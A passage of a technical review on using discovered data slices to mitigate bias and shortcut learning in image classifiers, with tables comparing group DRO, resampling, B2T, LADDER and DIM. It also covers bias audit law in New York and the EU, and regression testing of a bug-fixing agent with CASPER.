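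The choice of groups often mattered more than the choice of method. With group DRO and resampling, groups that combined the misleading attribute with the label generally helped, in some cases raising AUC by more than 0.07, while other groupings lowered it by up to 0.08. Grouping by the unrelated attribute alone produced a worse model than ordinary training in 10 of 16 experiments, and it lowered CFair's AUC on the digits by up to 0.14. Random groups were usually harmful too.

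The groups that showed a gap were also not the best ones for closing it. The next table gives average results for group DRO and resampling. The gap is the difference in accuracy between the two halves defined by the unrelated attribute.

| Groups used for mitigation | Accuracy on the worse-off half | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary training) | 70.5% | 6.4 points |
| Random | 69.3% | 7.5 points |
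| Unrelated attribute | 69.4% | 7.2 points |
| Unrelated attribute and label | 69.9% | 7.4 points |
| Misleading attribute and label | 77.9% | 3.2 points |
| Both attributes and label | 79.2% | 2.0 points |

The gaps varied by about 2 to 4 points between runs, so there is little evidence that the wrong groups widened the gap. But the wrong groups clearly did not improve accuracy on the worse-off half, while the right groups raised it by more than 7 points. The average gap comes mostly from the digits, where it was 19.4 points with ordinary training. On the comments and portraits it was less than 1 point, so there was little room to reduce it.

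### Distance from unbiased data

To explain these results, Alloula and colleagues calculate how close each grouping can bring the training data to the test data. The label and the two attributes define eight types of example, and each makes up an eighth of the test data. If type $k$ makes up a share $p_k$ of the training data after reweighting, the distance is

$$D = \frac{1}{8} \sum_{k=1}^{8} \ln \frac{1/8}{p_k}.$$

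This is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, and it is 0 when the eight shares are equal. (The paper writes the two distributions in the opposite order, but its figures match this formula.)

The table applies it to the X-rays. "Aligned" patients have both a pacemaker and fluid, or neither, and "conflicting" patients have only one. Sex A is the sex with the stronger correlation.

| | Training data | Resampled by sex | Resampled by pacemaker and diagnosis | Resampled by all three |
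|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex A, aligned | 47.5% | 47.5% | 27.1% | 25% |
| Sex A, conflicting | 2.5% | 2.5% | 10% | 25% |
| Sex B, aligned | 40% | 40% | 22.9% | 25% |
| Sex B, conflicting | 10% | 10% | 40% | 25% |
| Distance | 0.527 | 0.527 | 0.113 | 0 |

Resampling by sex changes nothing, because the training data already contain equal numbers of each sex. Resampling by pacemaker and diagnosis raises the share of conflicting patients from 12.5% to 50%, so a pacemaker no longer predicts fluid. But four fifths of those patients are of sex B. Resampling by sex as well as pacemaker and diagnosis removes this imbalance.

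Across the datasets, the correlation between this distance and the model's performance ranged from 0.73 to 0.97 in absolute value. But most groupings have a distance close to either 0.113 or 0.527, so the correlation mostly confirms that groupings work better when they use both the misleading attribute and the label. As the team acknowledges, a developer also can't calculate the distance without knowing which attributes matter and how common they will be when the model is in use.

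In the table, resampling by sex leaves the mix of patients unchanged, so a worse mix can't explain why the model did worse. For random groups, Alloula and colleagues suggest that the mitigation methods are less effective than ordinary training on the same data, which could also explain the results for sex. In a hospital with many more men than women, balancing the sexes would change the mix, and the model might do better or worse.

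Group DRO and resampling performed worse when more than 10% of the group labels were wrong, but still did better than ordinary training. Randomly splitting the correct groups into smaller ones made little difference. Discovered slices may therefore be good enough for training even if their labels are slightly inaccurate, as long as they capture the right attribute. However, the label errors in these tests were random, whereas the mistakes of a slice discovery method may coincide with the model's own errors.

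The study covers only spurious correlations that the researchers created by selecting or altering the data, so its results may not apply to rare groups or wrong labels. Its advice is still sensible: a gap between two groups is a reason to investigate, but not enough reason to use those groups for mitigation.

### A gap between the sexes that came from chest drains

The experiments imitate a real case. Researchers had noticed that chest X-ray classifiers performed differently for men and women, and some suspected that biological differences were the cause. According to Alloula and colleagues, Weng and colleagues tried resampling the data by sex and altering the parts of the X-ray that differ between men and women, but neither removed the gap.

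*Slicing Through Bias* (Olesen, Weng and colleagues, 2024) found a better explanation with a new slice discovery method. The method clusters X-rays with and without the disease separately, using the classifier's features, then ranks the clusters by how far the predicted probabilities are from the correct answers. For collapsed lungs, it again pointed to chest drains. For atelectasis, in which part of a lung loses its air, it pointed to heart monitor (ECG) cables, which nobody had previously reported as a problem.

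Men and women in the data differed in how often they had drains or cables. When the researchers balanced the test data for these objects, the classifier performed equally well for both sexes. This is good evidence that the objects caused the gap in performance, but balancing the test data doesn't repair the classifier, which would still miss collapsed lungs without drains in patients of either sex.

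An audit by sex would have correctly shown a gap but suggested the wrong repair. Forcing equal performance might even have made the model worse for one sex without improving it for the other. Olesen and colleagues recommend reducing the model's reliance on drains instead.

The chest-drain example warrants some caution because published figures for the share of patients with collapsed lungs who have drains differ substantially between studies, even for the same X-ray collection. Drains and cables are also visible. If a classifier relied on something that people can't see, a slice might contain nothing that a radiologist could name.

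### Reducing one shortcut and strengthening another

A *shortcut* is an irrelevant attribute that a model uses to predict the label. Models often use several, and *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2023) reports that reducing a model's reliance on one can increase its reliance on others.

In the paper's test set, UrbanCars, a classifier has to distinguish urban cars from country cars, and it can use two shortcuts: the background and an object that appears beside the car. According to *Visual Data Diagnosis and Debiasing with Concept Graphs* (2024), the correlation with the background and with the object holds in 95% of the training images of each type. If a developer balances the backgrounds so that they no longer predict the type of car, the object still does, so a model can keep its average loss low by relying on the object instead.

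Shortcuts also seem to compete during training. *MiMu* (2025) describes an experiment in which models learned from images with misleading backgrounds, misleading watermarks or both. Models trained with both relied less on the background than models trained with misleading backgrounds alone. Removing one shortcut could therefore plausibly make a model rely more on the other.

*Peel, Don't Whack* (2026) compares newer mitigation methods on UrbanCars. The table shows some of the results. The three middle columns give the change in accuracy when the background, the object or both contradict the type of car.

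| Method | Accuracy with the usual correlations | Background conflicts | Object conflicts | Both conflict | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 98.5% | −8.3 | −10.1 | −61.4 | 20.0% |
| Sebra | 91.9% | −3.8 | −14.8 | −23.2 | 60.3% |
| ShortcutProbe | 94.3% | −3.1 | −3.3 | −2.9 | 88.5% |
| Peel | 97.3% | −0.5 | −2.1 | +0.5 | 94.1% |

With ordinary training, either conflict alone lowers performance by 8 to 10 points, but the two together lower it by 61. A developer who found only the background slice would greatly underestimate the problem.

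Sebra reduced the loss from a conflicting background but increased the loss from a conflicting object, which is the pattern the 2023 paper warned about. The object result varied by 8 points between runs, so the increase could be chance. Worst-group accuracy still tripled. The other methods in the comparison reduced both losses, or reduced one and left the other about the same. Mitigation therefore risks strengthening a second shortcut, but doesn't always do so.

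Peel did best in this comparison when given a list of shortcuts written by hand. This is a reason to look for shortcuts before repairing the model, because people can only list the ones they know about. *Shortcut Learning in In-Context Learning* (2024), a survey of shortcuts in language models, identifies the interaction between shortcuts as a problem for future research and notes that it is harder to handle when the shortcuts are unknown.

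### Turning descriptions into group labels

An accurate description of a slice lets a developer automatically label the training data by group. Kim and colleagues put each B2T keyword with a high CLIP score into a phrase such as "a photo of a bird in the forest" and used CLIP to match every training image with the closest phrase. They then trained a new model with group DRO, using these matches as group labels.

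LADDER needs less training. It converts each image's match with a proposed attribute into a probability and counts the attribute as present if the probability is above 0.5. For each attribute, Ghosh and colleagues then select a balanced set of held-out images and retrain the classifier's last layer on them, which produces one corrected layer per attribute.

The table shows worst-group accuracy before and after these repairs. For comparison, the last column shows the accuracy of group DRO with true group labels in the B2T rows, and of last-layer retraining with known groups (DFR) in the LADDER rows.

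| Repair | Data | Ordinary training | With discovered groups | With known groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B2T | CelebA | 47.7% | 90.4% | 90.0% |
| B2T | Waterbirds | 62.6% | 90.7% | 89.9% |
| LADDER | CelebA | 62.2% | 88.9% | 87.1% |
| LADDER | Waterbirds | 69.1% | 91.4% | 88.2% |
| LADDER | Collapsed lungs | 60.3% | 76.2% | 70.5% |
| LADDER | Breast cancer (RSNA) | 69.8% | 76.4% | 71.2% |
| LADDER | Breast abnormalities (VinDr) | 45.6% | 82.5% | 68.1% |

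In these tests, discovered groups worked at least as well as known ones. B2T's labels did slightly better than the true ones, but the differences are within the variation between runs, so the safest conclusion is that the two performed equally well. The improvement came with a drop in average accuracy, from 94.9% to 93.2% on CelebA and from 97.3% to 92.1% on Waterbirds.

B2T's gains also look large partly because its baseline is weak. Compared with the carefully tuned ordinary training of Idrissi and colleagues, the gains would be about 11 points on CelebA and 5 on Waterbirds. Both datasets are also an easy test for a method that relies on keywords, because their biases are well known and have simple names.

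LADDER's results on medical images are more interesting, because radiological features are harder to name. But it is not obvious why the repair works. To classify a new image, LADDER uses the corrected layer for the attribute the image matches most closely. An X-ray without a chest tube is unlikely to match "chest tube" best, so LADDER usually won't use the layer that corrects for tubes. Perhaps the layers for related attributes, such as fluid in the chest, also reduce the model's reliance on tubes.

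Better descriptions led to somewhat better repairs. When Ghosh and colleagues replaced their usual captioning model with GPT-4o, LADDER's worst-group accuracy rose from 91.4% to 93.1% on Waterbirds and from 88.9% to 90.3% on CelebA. The same correction worked less well when they applied it to slices from Domino and FACTS. So although discovery and repair are separate tasks, poor discovery can limit repair.

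Researchers can also use slice discovery to check a repair. After training with group DRO, Kim and colleagues ran B2T again. The keyword "man" had disappeared from the errors on blond people, and the score for "seagull" among landbirds had fallen from 3.10 to 1.85. The score for "forest" among waterbirds fell only from 2.27 to 1.97, which suggests the new model still had some trouble with forest backgrounds.

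### Several weak groups in one class

*Discover and Mitigate Multiple Biased Subgroups in Image Classifiers* describes DIM, a method for classes with more than one weak group. On CIFAR-100, a classifier recognised 54.6% of aquatic mammals overall, but only 34% of beavers and 37% of whales. DIM finds several directions in CLIP's embedding and scores each image on all of them. A developer can use these scores to pick new training images from a larger collection, or as group labels for retraining, with partial labels for images that belong to several groups.

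The researchers tested both repairs on CIFAR-100 and on Breeds, a subset of ImageNet with 13 broad classes. The table shows accuracy on the worst subgroup of each class, averaged over the classes.

| Repair | CIFAR-100 | Breeds |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 24.8% | 52.4% |
| JTT, without discovered groups | 26.9% | 64.7% |
| Group DRO with Domino's groups | 25.9% | 65.2% |
| Group DRO with groups from failure directions | 26.7% | 63.2% |
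| Group DRO with DIM's groups | 27.2% | 66.8% |
| Group DRO with DIM's partial groups | 27.2% | 69.4% |
| New images chosen with failure directions | 33.7% | 71.6% |
| New images chosen with DIM | 35.6% | 72.5% |

Identifying the groups added little on CIFAR-100, where training with DIM's labels beat JTT by only 0.3 points. On Breeds, the advantage was 2.1 points with ordinary group labels and 4.7 with partial ones. DIM detected only 57.5% of the weak subgroups on CIFAR-100 and 61.5% on Breeds, so imperfect slices can evidently still help with training.

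Adding images helped most on both datasets, but the published comparison doesn't test adding the same number of randomly chosen images. Some of the improvement probably came from having more data of any kind, since overall accuracy on CIFAR-100 rose by more than 10 points along with accuracy on the weak groups.

### Collecting data for weak slices

Chen and colleagues used HiBug2's slices to choose new training data, starting with the slices on which the model did worst, and compared the results with those from the same amount of data chosen at random.

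| Task | New images | Original score | Random images | Images from weak slices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying bears | 500 | 0.780 | 0.817 | 0.839 |
| Estimating poses | 1,240 | 0.822 | 0.829 | 0.839 |
| Detecting objects | 500 | 0.651 | 0.655 | 0.683 |

Random images provided more than half of the improvement for the bears but only about an eighth for object detection, so choosing the right images mattered much more for object detection. These results come from separate test data and average five runs, which makes them some of the better evidence that discovery can help with repair. But they measure overall performance, so they don't show how much each weak slice improved.

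In a smaller experiment, Chen and colleagues repaired one slice to see what would happen to the others. They chose sitting white teddy bears, which the classifier often got wrong, and trained the classifier further on 20 new pictures of them.

| Group | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| The repaired slice | 50.0% | 87.5% |
| Error slices that share a tag with it | 84.0% | 86.2% |
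| Error slices that share no tag with it | 82.9% | 79.1% |

The repair also helped related slices, such as those containing other white bears. Slices with different descriptions may therefore share a weakness, so a developer may not need to repair each one separately. But accuracy on unrelated slices fell by 3.8 points. Chen and colleagues suspect the classifier had fitted the 20 new pictures too closely.

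This experiment is only a demonstration, since it repaired one slice and its percentages could come from as few as 16 pictures. The team had also chosen the slice for its low accuracy on the same validation data, so that accuracy might have risen somewhat after any retraining. Still, the experiment is a good reason to measure accuracy on every known slice after a repair, not only on the one that prompted it.

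### What else a slice is good for

Sometimes a developer can improve a model's results without retraining it. Kim and colleagues did this by adding B2T's keywords to the class names that CLIP compares with each picture. Keywords with high scores raised CLIP's worst-group accuracy from 76.2% to 80.0% on CelebA and from 50.3% to 61.7% on Waterbirds. Keywords with negative scores lowered it to 72.9% and 45.4%. The standard group names, such as "water", helped less than B2T's more specific keywords.

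People can also change how they use a model once they know its weakness. A hospital could keep the collapsed-lung detector but have a radiologist read X-rays without drains first. This protects patients while the developer looks for the cause, and the hospital can continue doing it if no repair works.

The law can also separate looking for bias from correcting it. New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, covers automated tools that substantially help employers decide whom to hire or promote. Employers must have an independent auditor check the tool for bias within the year before they use it, and publish a summary of the results. The audit compares outcomes by sex, race and ethnicity, so it won't find disparities between groups defined by other traits, and the law doesn't require employers to correct the disparities it does find. Article 10 of the EU's AI Act requires both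 steps. Providers of high-risk systems must examine their training, validation and test data for biases that could harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination, and take appropriate measures to detect, prevent and mitigate those biases. The Act as passed in 2024 set 2 August 2026 as the starting date for most high-risk systems, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay until as late as December 2027.

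Slices can also help developers decide what to test after they change a system. CASPER, a method by Muse and colleagues, does this for an agent that fixes software bugs. It divides 500 test tasks into slices of about 5 to 19 tasks so that developers can test a few tasks in place of the rest. Within each slice, the agent behaved similarly and either solved nearly all the tasks or failed nearly all of them, so a CASPER slice is not necessarily error-prone.

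After a change, such as a new prompt or language model, the developer runs one to four tasks from each slice. CASPER compares the agent's logs and results with those from before the change, so the developer can start by investigating the slices where the agent has most likely got worse.

An average can hide such declines. In one test, switching to a different language model raised the share of solved tasks from 56.4% to 63.4%, but the agent did worse on 13 of the 52 slices. Some of these declines may be due to chance, because a slice in which the agent had solved every task could only stay the same or get worse.

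Muse and colleagues measured how quickly a developer working down the list would find the slices that had got worse. When they ran one task per slice, about a tenth of all the tasks, CASPER's ranking was 8% to 34% better than a random order. With four tasks per slice, it was 37% to 46% better but required running more than 40% of the tasks. These figures are probably somewhat optimistic, because the team tried 12 versions of the ranking method and reported the best one for each type of change. They also tested only one kind of agent, and one of CASPER's measurements requires a known correct solution to each bug.
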